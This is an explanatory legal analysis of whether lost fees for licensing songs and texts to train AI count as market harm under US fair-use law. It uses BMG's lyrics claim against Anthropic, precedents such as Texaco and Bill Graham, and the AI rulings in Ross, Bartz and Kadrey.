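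Like BMG, other music companies have licensed some AI companies while suing others. Universal has licensed Udio and ElevenLabs, and its publishing business is suing Anthropic. Warner licensed Suno and, together with Sony, sued Anthropic in August 2026. Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Der KI-Round-up*, published in the German trade magazine MusikWoche, that most of the largest music companies had licensed at least some AI companies by December.

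### Has anyone paid to train on lyrics?

The Musixmatch deals are the closest in subject to BMG's claim because both involve lyrics. Musixmatch supplies lyrics and music data to other businesses, and BMG says Anthropic scraped BMG's songs from sites including Musixmatch. In October 2025, Musixmatch signed what Music Business Worldwide called "AI licensing deals" with major music publishers.

That label could cover very different permissions. Musixmatch might be allowed to use AI to translate lyrics, sort songs by mood or improve its search results. It might also be allowed to train a model that writes new lyrics, or to supply lyrics to AI developers for their own training. Only the last two permissions would resemble the licence that BMG says Anthropic should have bought, and it isn't clear that the publishers agreed to either. Without knowing the terms, we can't treat these deals as proof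 that publishers sell lyrics for training text generators.

Musixmatch's newer services include Sentinel, which is meant to prevent copying. It detects copyrighted material in real time, and Suno became its first customer in August 2026, according to Music Week's *BMG and Suno announce global AI music alliance*. Suno says it screens the audio and lyrics that users upload for unauthorised use. An AI company can therefore buy a service from a lyrics business without buying the right to train on lyrics.

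The trade groups argue in their brief that Anthropic's copying affects "an existing licensing market for use of lyrical works for 'training'". Judging by their titles, none of the news reports and announcements the groups cite describes the developer of a general-purpose model paying to train on lyrics. The groups represent most of the American music business and had every reason to cite such a deal if they could. There may be confidential or newer deals, but the absence of a public example in March 2026 suggests that the market for licensing lyrics to train general-purpose models was small or didn't exist yet.

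Even Suno may not need to train a model to write lyrics. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman said that Suno used "various LLMs", or large language models, to write them. If someone asked for a hip-hop song about a road trip, a language model wrote the lyrics, and Suno's own model set them to music in the requested style. The interview is undated, so Suno may work differently now.

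Suno's music model has to learn how singers perform words, so training it on a song involves copying the lyrics in the recording. Claude instead learns from lyrics as text. If Suno still gets its words from outside language models, it pays music companies for music and relies on models of the same general kind as Claude for lyrics. BMG's licence to Suno would then be weak evidence of what a developer would pay to use lyrics for generating text.

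### What have general-purpose AI developers licensed?

Developers of general-purpose models have paid for other kinds of writing. The trade groups cite several deals with news organisations. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, licensed news stories from the Associated Press in July 2023. It signed deals with The Atlantic and Vox Media in May 2024 and with Time in June 2024. Amazon signed an AI licensing deal with The New York Times in May 2025.

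These buyers are much more like Anthropic than Suno is. Their deals undermine any general claim that companies building large language models could never negotiate with copyright owners. They also show that such companies will sometimes pay for text even though much of it can be copied from the web.

AI companies' reasons for licensing news may not apply to lyrics, though. The Atlantic and Vox Media both described their deals as partnerships covering products as well as content, so the agreements were about more than training data. News publishers also produce new stories every day, and a developer that has already copied a publisher's archive still needs those stories if its chatbot is to answer questions about current events. The lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" haven't changed since 1967, so a developer that already has a copy has much less reason to pay for continuing access.

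The music deals cover songs, including BMG's own, but the buyers mostly make music products. The news deals involve buyers more like Anthropic, but they cover journalism rather than lyrics. BMG can use both to argue that a market for licensing lyrics is likely to develop, which is easier to support than a claim that one already exists.

Estimates of the size of the market don't fill this gap. The trade groups cite a March 2026 report on AI training datasets by Fortune Business Insights, a market-research firm. It covers all kinds of training data, including photographs, recorded speech and examples that workers label to order. Much of that spending pays for collecting and labelling data rather than for permission to copy existing works, so even rapid growth in the total wouldn't show that AI developers pay for lyrics.

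## When does a lost licence fee count as market harm?

Even if AI companies routinely licensed lyrics, a court would still have to decide whether Anthropic harmed BMG by not buying a licence. Suppose a publisher charges $10 a song for permission to quote its lyrics, and a critic quotes a line from each of 1,000 songs in a book of reviews without asking. The publisher could claim to have lost $10,000. If it had charged $100 a song, it could claim $100,000, even though the critic wrote the same book and nobody bought fewer songs because of it. The publisher could claim the same loss from a comedian who parodied those songs without permission.

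This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the critic and the comedian needed permission. If judges counted every unpaid fee as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner, since someone who relies on fair use has by definition not paid.

Under the "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" test, a publisher can count a lost fee for printing lyrics on greetings cards as market harm, because such licensing is an ordinary part of its business. It can't count a lost fee for parodies, because authors are unlikely to license people to mock them, as the Supreme Court observed in *Campbell*. The test is harder to apply to new technology. The law professor James Gibson asked in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007) who could say whether owners are "likely" to develop a market for a use nobody foresaw.

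### Photocopies, a quilt and television clips

The test comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1994), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states. Its rulings don't bind Judge Lee, but it hears many publishing cases and other courts often follow it. Eighty-three publishers sued the oil company Texaco over journal articles that its 400 to 500 researchers photocopied, according to the Copyright Office's case summary, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*. The trial focused on one chemical engineer, who had copied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* for his files.

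The publishers had little evidence that photocopying had reduced their subscriptions. But companies could buy permission to photocopy from the Copyright Clearance Center, a clearing house founded in 1977, and two of the three judges counted the fees Texaco hadn't paid as market harm. In their view, copying is less fair when the copier has an easy way to pay, and this reasoning would be circular only if having a way to pay decided the fair use question by itself. They also thought the engineer's copying wasn't transformative, since he wanted the articles for the same reason as any other reader.

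Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, writing that "the market will not crystallize unless courts reject the fair use argument". He meant that companies would have little reason to buy photocopying licences until a court required them to, so the majority was helping to create the market it relied on. Gibson (2020) quotes this passage approvingly in *Rights Accretion Redux*.

By 1999 the Clearance Center was trying to sell photocopying licences to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department for advice. *Whether Government Reproduction of Copyrighted Materials Invariably is a "Fair Use"* (Moss, 1999) concluded that government photocopying isn't always fair use but often is. It advised agencies that negotiated a licence to limit it to copying that would otherwise infringe. Private companies don't always limit their licences this way, and a blanket licence may cover much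 copying that was lawful anyway.

The Second Circuit applied the *Texaco* test to set decoration in *Ringgold v. Black Entertainment Television* (1997). A poster of a quilt by the artist Faith Ringgold had hung on a sitcom set, visible for less than 27 seconds in total. The court said Ringgold could win the fourth factor by showing a traditional, reasonable or likely market for licensing her work as set decoration, even if she didn't show that she had sold fewer posters or received fewer licensing requests. She had evidence that people often asked to use the work. The court sent the case back to the trial court. As in *Texaco*, the copier had used the work for its original purpose, here decorating a room.

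*Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) is more helpful to copyright owners, because Fox won even though the copying had a new purpose. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels. For $500 a month, customers could search the recordings by keyword and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The Second Circuit accepted that this was somewhat transformative, since it helped people find broadcasts they would otherwise have missed. But TVEyes's sales showed that customers would pay for searchable clips, and the court held that TVEyes was depriving Fox of licensing revenue by supplying Fox's programmes without paying. Those customers, however, were watching the programmes themselves. The court didn't decide whether Fox could have charged for a search index that showed no clips, because Fox hadn't challenged the search function on appeal.

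### Fees that an owner can't claim

The leading decision against counting lost fees is the Second Circuit's *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley Limited* (2006). Dorling Kindersley published a 480-page history of the Grateful Dead with more than 2,000 images. Seven were small reproductions of concert posters and tickets to which Bill Graham Archives claimed the copyright. The publisher had asked for a licence but couldn't agree on a fee with Bill Graham Archives, and printed the images anyway.

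The archive had good evidence that publishers pay for pictures. It had licensed its posters to other publishers, and Dorling Kindersley had paid other owners for images in the same book. The court still found no market harm. The posters had advertised concerts, while the book used them as historical evidence that the concerts took place. The judges considered that use transformative and held that owners can't block a transformative use by selling licences for it. Dorling Kindersley's willingness to pay for images also didn't prove that it was legally required to.

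A footnote leaves some room for owners with better evidence. The judges observed that the archive's earlier licences were for large, prominent reproductions, including one on a book cover, which were "markedly different" from thumbnails on a timeline. In *Texaco*, they said, the publishers had lost fees from a substantially similar use. This comparison would be irrelevant if an owner could never claim a fee for a transformative use. But the room is narrow, because Dorling Kindersley had paid fees for other pictures in the same book, which is a very close comparison, and the court still found no market harm.

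The court took its rule from *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), in which the Second Circuit ruled for the owner of the sitcom *Seinfeld* against the publisher of a trivia book about the show. The owner seemed to have little interest in publishing trivia books, but the court protected its right to enter or ignore that market. Licence sales are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to count. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), which concerned a searchable database of library books, the same court stated the limit more strictly, saying that a lost fee counts only when the new use substitutes for the original.

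### The decisions that bind BMG's judge

Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which adopted the *Bill Graham* rule in *Tresóna Multimedia, LLC v. Burbank High School Vocal Music Association* (2020). A Californian high-school choir had performed an 18-minute show about a town suffering from drought. The show included about 20 seconds of Olivia Newton-John's song "Magic", with a new arrangement and some new words. Tresóna, a company that licenses music for such shows, sued the choir's director, its fundraising club and several parents.

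The court considered the arrangement transformative and held that Tresóna "was not harmed by the loss of any fees" for licensing the song, even though Tresóna's whole business was selling licences. The ruling strongly supports Anthropic on the principle, but the facts are very different. The judges said they were especially swayed by how little of the song the choir had used and by the non-profit educational purpose, whereas Anthropic is a commercial developer that allegedly copied entire lyrics.

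In *Seltzer v. Green Day* (2013), the band Green Day used an artist's drawing of a screaming face in a video backdrop for its concerts. The artist had once licensed the drawing for a music video, but he gave the court few details of that deal. The court found that the band had given the drawing a new meaning and that its use was fair, though it called the case "close and difficult".

Two other Ninth Circuit decisions favour copyright owners. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the property website Zillow had used a photography company's pictures of houses on a home-improvement site. The company had licensed only a handful of pictures for secondary uses, but the court accepted that Zillow's use could harm a potential market for such licences. In *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a publisher had illustrated an online article with a photographer's pictures of a temporary lake in Death Valley. The photographer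 had already licensed them to several publications for similar purposes, so widespread unlicensed use would clearly reduce his income. The court considered neither use transformative. *VHT* suggests that BMG wouldn't need many licences to show a market, but *Tresóna* would still count against BMG if training is transformative.

The Ninth Circuit has also ruled on lyrics, in *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008). Leadsinger made a karaoke microphone that played songs and displayed their words on a television. It already had licences to reproduce the songs, but BMG Music Publishing demanded a further fee for the lyrics. Leadsinger asked the courts to declare that it didn't have to pay, and lost. The judges held that displaying the words for people to sing along was commercial and not transformative.

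Bertelsmann sold that company, BMG Music Publishing, to Universal in 2007 and started today's BMG the following year. The winner in *Leadsinger* therefore belongs to Universal, whose publishers are suing Anthropic in Concord I, and today's BMG can cite the decision only as any other publisher could. The decision is of limited use on lost fees because the court presumed that Leadsinger's commercial copying would harm the market and didn't examine what lyric licences sold for or who bought them. It is stronger authority for BMG's complaint that Claude displays lyrics to users than for its complaint about training.

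### What did *Warhol* change?

In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court made it harder to call a use transformative. *Vanity Fair* had paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 in 1984 to let Andy Warhol base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made a series from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine company Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series on a cover, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

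The Court considered only the first factor and held, by seven votes to two, that it favoured Goldsmith because the foundation had sold the picture for substantially the same purpose as her photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. Warhol may have given the portrait a new meaning, but that wasn't enough. The ruling weakens *Seltzer* and *Tresóna*, in which the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the new meaning that the band and the choir had added. It weakens *Bill Graham* less, because the posters in that case served a new purpose.

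The Court also treated transformation as a matter of degree and weighed it against the commercial nature of the use. It examined the sale to Condé Nast on its own, without deciding whether Warhol's original paintings were fair use. A judge who follows that method might find that training on a lyric is fair use but reciting it to a user is not.

The justices considered the market for the pictures, though they didn't decide when a lost fee counts as market harm. They noted that *People* magazine had paid Goldsmith $1,000 to use one of her photographs of Prince in its commemorative issue, which showed that she and the foundation were licensing pictures for the same purpose. Licences can therefore help a copyright owner under the first factor as well as the fourth. BMG would struggle to use this argument, because songwriters don't write songs for training language models.

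### Does a real market cure the circularity?

The cases are more consistent with each other than the quotations from them suggest. The table omits *Leadsinger* because the court presumed market harm there.

| Case | Was the use transformative? | Evidence of licensing | Did the lost fee count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Texaco* | No | A clearing house sold photocopying licences | Yes |
| *Ringgold* | No | People often asked to license the artist's work | It could, but the court sent the case back |
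| *VHT* | No | A handful of licences | Yes |
| *McGucken* | No | Licences to several publications | Yes |
| *TVEyes* | Somewhat | TVEyes's customers paid $500 a month | Yes |
| *Bill Graham* | Yes | The publisher paid for other images in the book | No |
| *Seltzer* | Yes | One licence for a music video | No |
| *Tresóna* | Yes | The company's business was licensing | No |

Whether the judges considered the use transformative explains nearly all of these results. They counted the lost fee, or were prepared to, when the use wasn't transformative, and didn't count it when the use clearly was. The amount of licensing doesn't explain the results, since a handful of licences was enough in *VHT*, while an established trade in licensing pictures made no difference in *Bill Graham*.

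This limits how much any licensing deal can help a copyright owner. If Judge Lee decides that training Claude on lyrics is highly transformative, she can follow *Tresóna* and disregard the lost fees. If she decides that it isn't transformative at all, the fees will probably count, but BMG would already have a strong case without them. Licences matter most when a use is partly transformative, as in *TVEyes*, and more uses probably fall into that category because of *Warhol*.

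It is still unclear whether a lost licence fee counts as market harm when owners have a large, active market in licences for a strongly transformative use. *Bill Graham* and *Tresóna* suggest that it doesn't. But those cases involved seven small pictures and 20 seconds of a song, and neither court had to consider an industry that copies millions of entire works while some of its members pay for licences. Federal judges had to address that situation in the AI cases *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

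The best argument for counting the fees is economic. In 1982, the law professor Wendy Gordon set out the influential view that fair use exists for worthwhile uses that would otherwise be lost because bargaining over permission is too difficult or expensive. If companies are agreeing licences, that justification no longer applies. According to Gibson, scholars who reject the economic view often reach a similar conclusion, because they think fair use should reflect the customs of the people involved.

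But an owner could then turn almost any fair use into a paid one by finding a few buyers. A comedian would lose the right to parody a song once its publisher began selling parody licences. Owners can reply that training is different, because a publisher that refuses to license parodies may be suppressing criticism, while one that licenses training just wants to be paid. That distinction is fair, but the court in *Bill Graham* found fair use even though the archive was willing to sell a licence and the book wasn't criticising the archive's posters.

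The *Bill Graham* rule also has a weakness. A judge who finds a use transformative under the first factor relies on the same finding under the fourth to dismiss the lost fee. The fourth factor is supposed to be the most important, but for lost fees it only repeats the first. The rule avoids the owner's circular argument, but it ignores evidence about what people in the industry actually pay for.

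### Why pay for a use that is probably fair?

Suppose a company thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a fair-use case and a 20% chance of losing $10 million. Its expected loss is $2 million, so it should accept a licence offered at $1 million, even though the law probably lets it use the work for free. If going to court would also cost $3 million in legal fees, a licence at any price below $5 million would save the company money on average.

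Statutory damages can strengthen the incentive to buy a licence. The critic who quoted 1,000 songs could have bought permission for $10,000. If she loses in court, the statutory minimum of $750 a song would cost her $750,000. A 2% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of $15,000, so even if she is 98% sure that her book is fair use, she would save money on average by buying the licence.

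Gibson argued in 2007 that buying licences to be safe gradually changes the law. In his hypothetical example, a user with an 80% chance of winning a fair use case buys a licence anyway. Others do the same, and within a few years there is a licensing market. Courts then count the lost fees as market harm, and the next user's chance of winning falls to 20%. Uses that once seemed perfectly safe start to look doubtful, so people begin to license those too. Gibson called this process "doctrinal feedback". His account of the film industry shows how strong the pressure to license can be. Insurers and distributors expect film-makers to get permission for everything they use, and one film that reportedly cost $218 to make needed $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

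Owners can speed the process up. Gibson noted in 2020 that an owner could offer cheap licences to establish a market, then raise the price once users had lost their fair-use argument. Owners can also pressure users into buying licences. The Ninth Circuit found that Tresóna had exaggerated its rights in letters that appeared "specifically designed to frighten" the choir's director and fundraising club into buying them. The company had claimed exclusive rights in 79 songs, but the court found that it had standing to sue over only one of the four songs in the case.

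AI developers don't fit the theory perfectly. Gibson expected the most caution where copying is easy to spot and several businesses have to approve a project. He expected less in software, because companies usually keep their source code secret. Training is also easy to hide, and Suno trained its earlier models without licences from the major record companies. But once those companies had sued, Suno had a strong reason to be cautious. Fear of liability may better explain why AI companies buy licences after copying than why they would ask for permission first.

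### How well has Gibson's argument held up?

In 2020, Gibson reviewed the responses to his article and conceded two main points. He had assumed that people who use copyrighted works dislike risk, but the law professors Steven Horowitz and Andres Sawicki argued that they may be more willing to take risks than most people. Gibson accepted this but decided that attitudes to risk mattered less than he had once thought. Legal fees, injunctions and statutory damages give even a company that is indifferent to risk good reasons to pay for a licence, as in the $1 million example.

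Gibson had also thought that users would find it almost impossible to join together in refusing to buy licences, because a film-maker who refuses while everyone else pays becomes an easier target. But in 2005 documentary makers, led by the scholars Patricia Aufderheide and Peter Jaszi, published a joint statement of the uses they considered fair, and persuaded insurers to accept it. Gibson was glad to have been wrong. AI developers could try something similar, though they would be harder to organise now that several have signed deals.

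Gordon replied that some uses are fair for reasons that have nothing to do with markets. In the 1984 *Betamax* case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later. Streaming services may have undermined that decision if it rested on the difficulty of selling permission to each household, but not if it rested on people's privacy at home. Gibson agreed with her. By the same reasoning, a market for AI training licences would be a poor answer to anyone who thinks that learning from published work should be free in principle.

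Other critics thought Gibson had exaggerated the uncertainty. Pamela Samuelson, Neil Netanel and Matthew Sag sorted past decisions into groups and found clearer patterns than the law's reputation suggests. In Sag's study, according to Gibson, a defendant had an 87% chance of winning if the use was transformative, the copying was partial and the defendant was an individual. Gibson answered that this still leaves plenty of doubt, and that he advises his consulting clients to buy licences even when he is fairly confident they would win. An AI company that copies whole works doesn't meet the last two of Sag's conditions, so it has more reason to worry than the defendants in that group.

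These replies don't overturn the basic point that permission is worth only what it would cost a company to go without it. If everyone knew training on lyrics was fair use, nobody would pay for permission alone, though they might still pay for clean files or new material. If everyone knew it was unlawful, the price might approach what the lyrics were worth to the developer. While the law is uncertain, the price depends partly on what buyers expect judges to decide. A judge who treats that price as proof that the owner was entitled to it is therefore relying on buyers' predictions of her own ruling.

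### How much do settlement licences prove?

Licences that also settle a dispute, such as BMG's with Suno, are the hardest to interpret, partly because some of the price may reflect what both sides save by avoiding a trial.

Federal Rule of Evidence 408 stops parties from using a settlement to prove or disprove the claim it settled, or how much that claim was worth. This lets people compromise without admitting anything. Judges disagree about how far the rule protects a settlement with someone outside the case, and they can admit such a settlement for other purposes. A copyright owner might offer one to show that a market exists, but the copier can object that this is another way of proving that the copying was unlawful.

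Patent courts have more experience with this, because they often work out what an infringer should have paid for a licence. The Supreme Court held in *Rude v. Westcott* (1889) that a payment to settle an infringement claim doesn't establish what the invention is worth. In *LaserDynamics v. Quanta* (2012), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that a trial judge should have excluded a $6 million settlement. The company that paid it had signed shortly before its own trial, after the judge had repeatedly punished it for misconduct. But in *Prism v. Sprint* (2017), the same court let a patent owner use its settlement with AT&T as evidence against Sprint. It recognised that a settlement can understate a patent's value, because the owner might have lost, or overstate it, because the defendant wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

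Those disputes were about how much an infringer owed, whereas in a fair-use case the court decides whether the copier owed anything. That is a reason to be more cautious about settlements, since a company can agree to pay without believing it did anything wrong. Gibson wanted copyright judges to learn from patent courts, which discount licences when the fee is suspiciously low or the buyer also gets something else of value. He proposed that judges ask why a market exists as well as whether it does. They would give little weight to licences in industries where projects are expensive, buyers are wealthy and the copied material goes into a new work, and more weight to licences where a copier takes a whole work and adds little to it.

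AI training has features of both. Models are expensive to build and developers usually have a lot to lose, so they may take a licence out of caution. But they generally copy whole works. The result would depend on how much the developer adds, so the judge would again have to decide whether training is transformative.

Google's book-scanning project shows how misleading a settlement can be. In 2008 Google agreed to pay $125 million to settle lawsuits by authors and publishers, in a deal that would also have licensed its future use of the books. A judge rejected the agreement in 2011 because it went far beyond the dispute before him. Google went back to arguing fair use against the authors, and in 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that its scanning and search service was fair. Gibson argued that if the judge had approved the settlement, other companies that wanted to scan books might have been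 unable to claim fair use, because Google would have been paying to do the same thing.

A settlement can show that licensing is practical, whatever led the parties to sign it. If an AI company says it couldn't have found the owners of so many works and agreed a price with them, a signed agreement covering a large catalogue is good evidence against that. The court in *Texaco* relied on a similar point, since the Clearance Center gave companies an easy way to pay. But the agreement is much weaker evidence that the company needed permission, or that a competitor who didn't buy a licence took money that belonged to the owner.

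## What have courts said about training licences in AI cases?

US judges disagree about whether copyright owners can count lost training fees as market harm. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware counted them against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, and an appeals court upheld his decision in September 2026. In June 2025 two judges in the Californian district where Judge Lee sits refused to count them in book authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta. The judges differed mainly over the purpose of the copying. The Delaware judge thought Ross had copied for much the same purpose as the original, while the Californian judges thought training a chatbot was highly transformative.

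### *Ross*: a market without any sales

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database that lawyers pay to search. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's opinion. Ross wanted to build a rival search engine that would answer plain-English questions with passages from court opinions. Nobody owns the opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them, but it had to train its software to match questions with the passages that answered them.

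Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and Thomson Reuters declined, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross trained its software on the memos, but the software showed customers only text from the opinions, never the headnotes.

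Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, first considered fair use in 2023 and left it to a jury. He was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license its headnotes for AI training and whether Ross competed with Westlaw, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled, without a trial, that copying 2,243 of the headnotes wasn't fair use. He found that Ross had harmed Westlaw's existing business, and also held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough".

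Ross bore the burden of proof, which explains much of this reversal. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) says Ross lost the fourth factor because it hadn't produced enough evidence that it wasn't building a substitute, or that there was no potential market for licensing training data. The absence of a potential market is hard to prove, and Thomson Reuters didn't have to name a buyer or a price.

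Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, so it can hardly have lost a fee from Ross. The decision therefore protects its control over the headnotes more than any income from them. This is consistent with the *Seinfeld* trivia case, in which the court protected the owner's right to stay out of a market. BMG's complaint is different because BMG says it wanted to be paid.

### What did the Third Circuit add?

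Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross competed with the copyright owner more directly than Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do. At the hearing, Ross's lawyer conceded that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

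On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted material was fair use, and it ruled for Thomson Reuters. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to build a direct competitor, and for a very similar purpose.

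Ross argued that it used the headnotes only in its training process, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The court considered this use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies ultimately used headnotes to help people find relevant law (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Ross could have written its training questions from the free court opinions, but used headnotes because they were quicker. The court said that "ease is not a justification for copying".

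That reasoning could hurt Anthropic if a judge described Claude's purpose broadly enough. Someone who asks Claude for a song about heartbreak wants roughly what a music fan wants from a lyric. But Claude also writes software and summarises contracts, and few people use Westlaw or a lyrics site for those tasks. Ross's search engine had a single purpose, which it shared with Westlaw.

The court also found that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly ...", as quoted in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Thomson Reuters was already using its headnotes to train its own products, including an AI search function. It hadn't licensed them to other companies for training, but the court held that this didn't mean there was no market.

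This is the most useful statement about training licences that any appeals court has given copyright owners. It suggests that an owner can show a market exists without any sales, partly by pointing to its own use of the material. The court also described the market as it stood in 2026, although Ross had shut its platform in 2021, so an owner might be able to rely on deals that other companies signed years after the copying.

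Ross would probably have lost the fourth factor even without the court's finding about a licensing market. The court found that Ross's use was barely transformative and that Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Mills therefore goes too far in reading the decision as a rule that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

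The court also limited its decision to the kind of AI Ross had built, which retrieved existing passages and couldn't write new ones. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that the judges deliberately stressed this limit, but that copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately. The decision binds trial judges in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Judge Lee can consider it but doesn't have to follow it.

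### *Bartz*: a market that authors can't claim

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over the scanned and pirated books it had copied to build its central library and train Claude. They didn't allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Judge William Alsup said they would have had "a different case" if it had.

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. The authors argued that Anthropic had harmed an emerging market for training licences. Anthropic replied that such a market couldn't work, because negotiating with so many authors would cost more than the licences were worth. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that it was "not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit".

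Alsup held that the authors had no right to the licence fees, however many AI companies chose to pay them. Under his reasoning, new deals do not weaken Anthropic's position. A judge who followed him would give BMG's agreement with Suno almost no weight on this point, and would reach the same result even if every record company in the country had signed a similar agreement.

Alsup held, however, that keeping the pirated library wasn't fair use, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. In his view, each pirated copy displaced a sale, because Anthropic could have bought the book.

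The loss he recognised was therefore the price of a book, which is far easier to establish than the price of a training licence. BMG could make the same argument about the songbooks that Anthropic allegedly torrented, since shops sell them. The argument is harder to make about lyrics that Anthropic allegedly copied from websites, because readers normally pay nothing to see them, so Anthropic didn't avoid buying a copy. It may still have breached the sites' terms.

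### What did Anthropic's $1.5 billion pay for?

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books. He then allowed the authors to sue on behalf of a large class of copyright owners, which greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Mills, and required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files.

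The settlement covered about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees. It released Anthropic from claims over what it had already done, after a judge had held that training was fair use but keeping a pirated library wasn't. The settlement gave Anthropic no permission to train on the books in future, so the per-book figure isn't the price of a training licence, though copyright owners have an obvious interest in presenting it as one.

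Anthropic's potential liability is a better explanation for the price. The class could have won about $362 million at the statutory minimum of $750 per book, or $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement, which few companies could survive. Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Those limits would have been the same whether a training licence for a novel was worth $10 or $10,000.

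At the same rate, the 493 songs on BMG's list would bring in about $1.5 million. BMG might use the figure in settlement talks if it can show that Anthropic pirated its songbooks. But it is weak evidence of what a developer would pay to train on a lyric it had obtained lawfully.

The settlement also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review Alsup's reasoning. Other judges can still cite his decision, but it doesn't bind them, even in the same district.

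### *Kadrey*: why the lost fee didn't count

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences and had approached publishers, but it abandoned the effort and downloaded the books from pirate libraries.

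Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains. He rejected both of their main arguments.

The authors first argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books. But even with prompts designed to extract the text, experts couldn't get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of them, too little to replace reading the book. BMG may do better with this argument because lyrics are so short that 50 words can be most of a chorus.

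The authors also said that Meta had deprived them of fees for training licences. Chhabria called this argument circular. Relying on *Tresóna*, the Ninth Circuit's decision about the high-school choir, he held that the loss of a fee for a transformative use isn't a harm the law recognises. Meta's interest in buying licences made no difference, just as Dorling Kindersley's payments for other pictures had made none in *Bill Graham*.

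Meta won, but Chhabria wrote that the decision didn't establish that the company's training was lawful, only that these authors had made the wrong arguments and failed to support the right one. The decision applied only to the thirteen plaintiffs, so other authors could still sue. It also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while torrenting them.

### How would market dilution work?

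Chhabria thought the authors should have argued market dilution. In this argument, a developer copies thousands of novels to train a model, which can then help anyone produce a passable novel in a fraction of the usual time. People publish these novels in large numbers, and some readers buy them instead of books by human authors, or never find the human authors' books among them. Authors earn less, and some stop writing.

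Chhabria thought this harm counted because copyright exists to give people an incentive to create. He said the theory could win and would often defeat fair use, even where the training was highly transformative. But the authors had barely mentioned it and had no useful evidence. Meta's expert had analysed sales of their books and found no effect from Llama.

He expected the harm to vary with the kind of work. A model might badly damage the market for typical romance or spy novels, whose readers often want another book of the same sort. It would do less harm to the market for news reporting, because a model trained on old articles can't report new events. He suggested that famous authors such as Agatha Christie would be relatively safe because readers would still buy their books, but that a new writer of her kind might never get noticed.

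On this reasoning, BMG has chosen weak examples. Few people who want "What a Wonderful World" or "Uptown Funk" will accept a new lyric on the same theme instead. BMG would probably have more success with little-known songs that companies license because they need something cheerful and affordable for an advertisement, and it might have thousands of those in its catalogue.

An owner also has to show how much of the damage came from copying protected works. Chhabria wanted to compare the market if developers can copy the books with the market if they can't. Suppose a songwriter's income from greetings cards falls from $10,000 a year to $6,000 after card companies start using a chatbot. If a chatbot trained only on old poems and licensed text would have cut it to $6,500, copying the unlicensed lyrics caused only $500 of the $4,000 loss. Nobody can observe the effect of the chatbot trained without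 the lyrics, so each side would have to hire experts to estimate it.

Even a strong case on dilution wouldn't make the lost licence fee count as evidence of harm, though either theory could lead to AI companies paying for licences. Chhabria expected companies that lost on dilution to find a way to pay copyright owners, and he dismissed the idea that adverse rulings would stop the technology. A licensing market would then be a result of the ruling, whereas the lost-fee argument uses that market as a reason for the ruling.

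### Are chatbots like schoolchildren?

Alsup had already rejected the market dilution argument. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce "an explosion of competing works". He said copyright law aims to encourage original writing and doesn't protect authors from competition.

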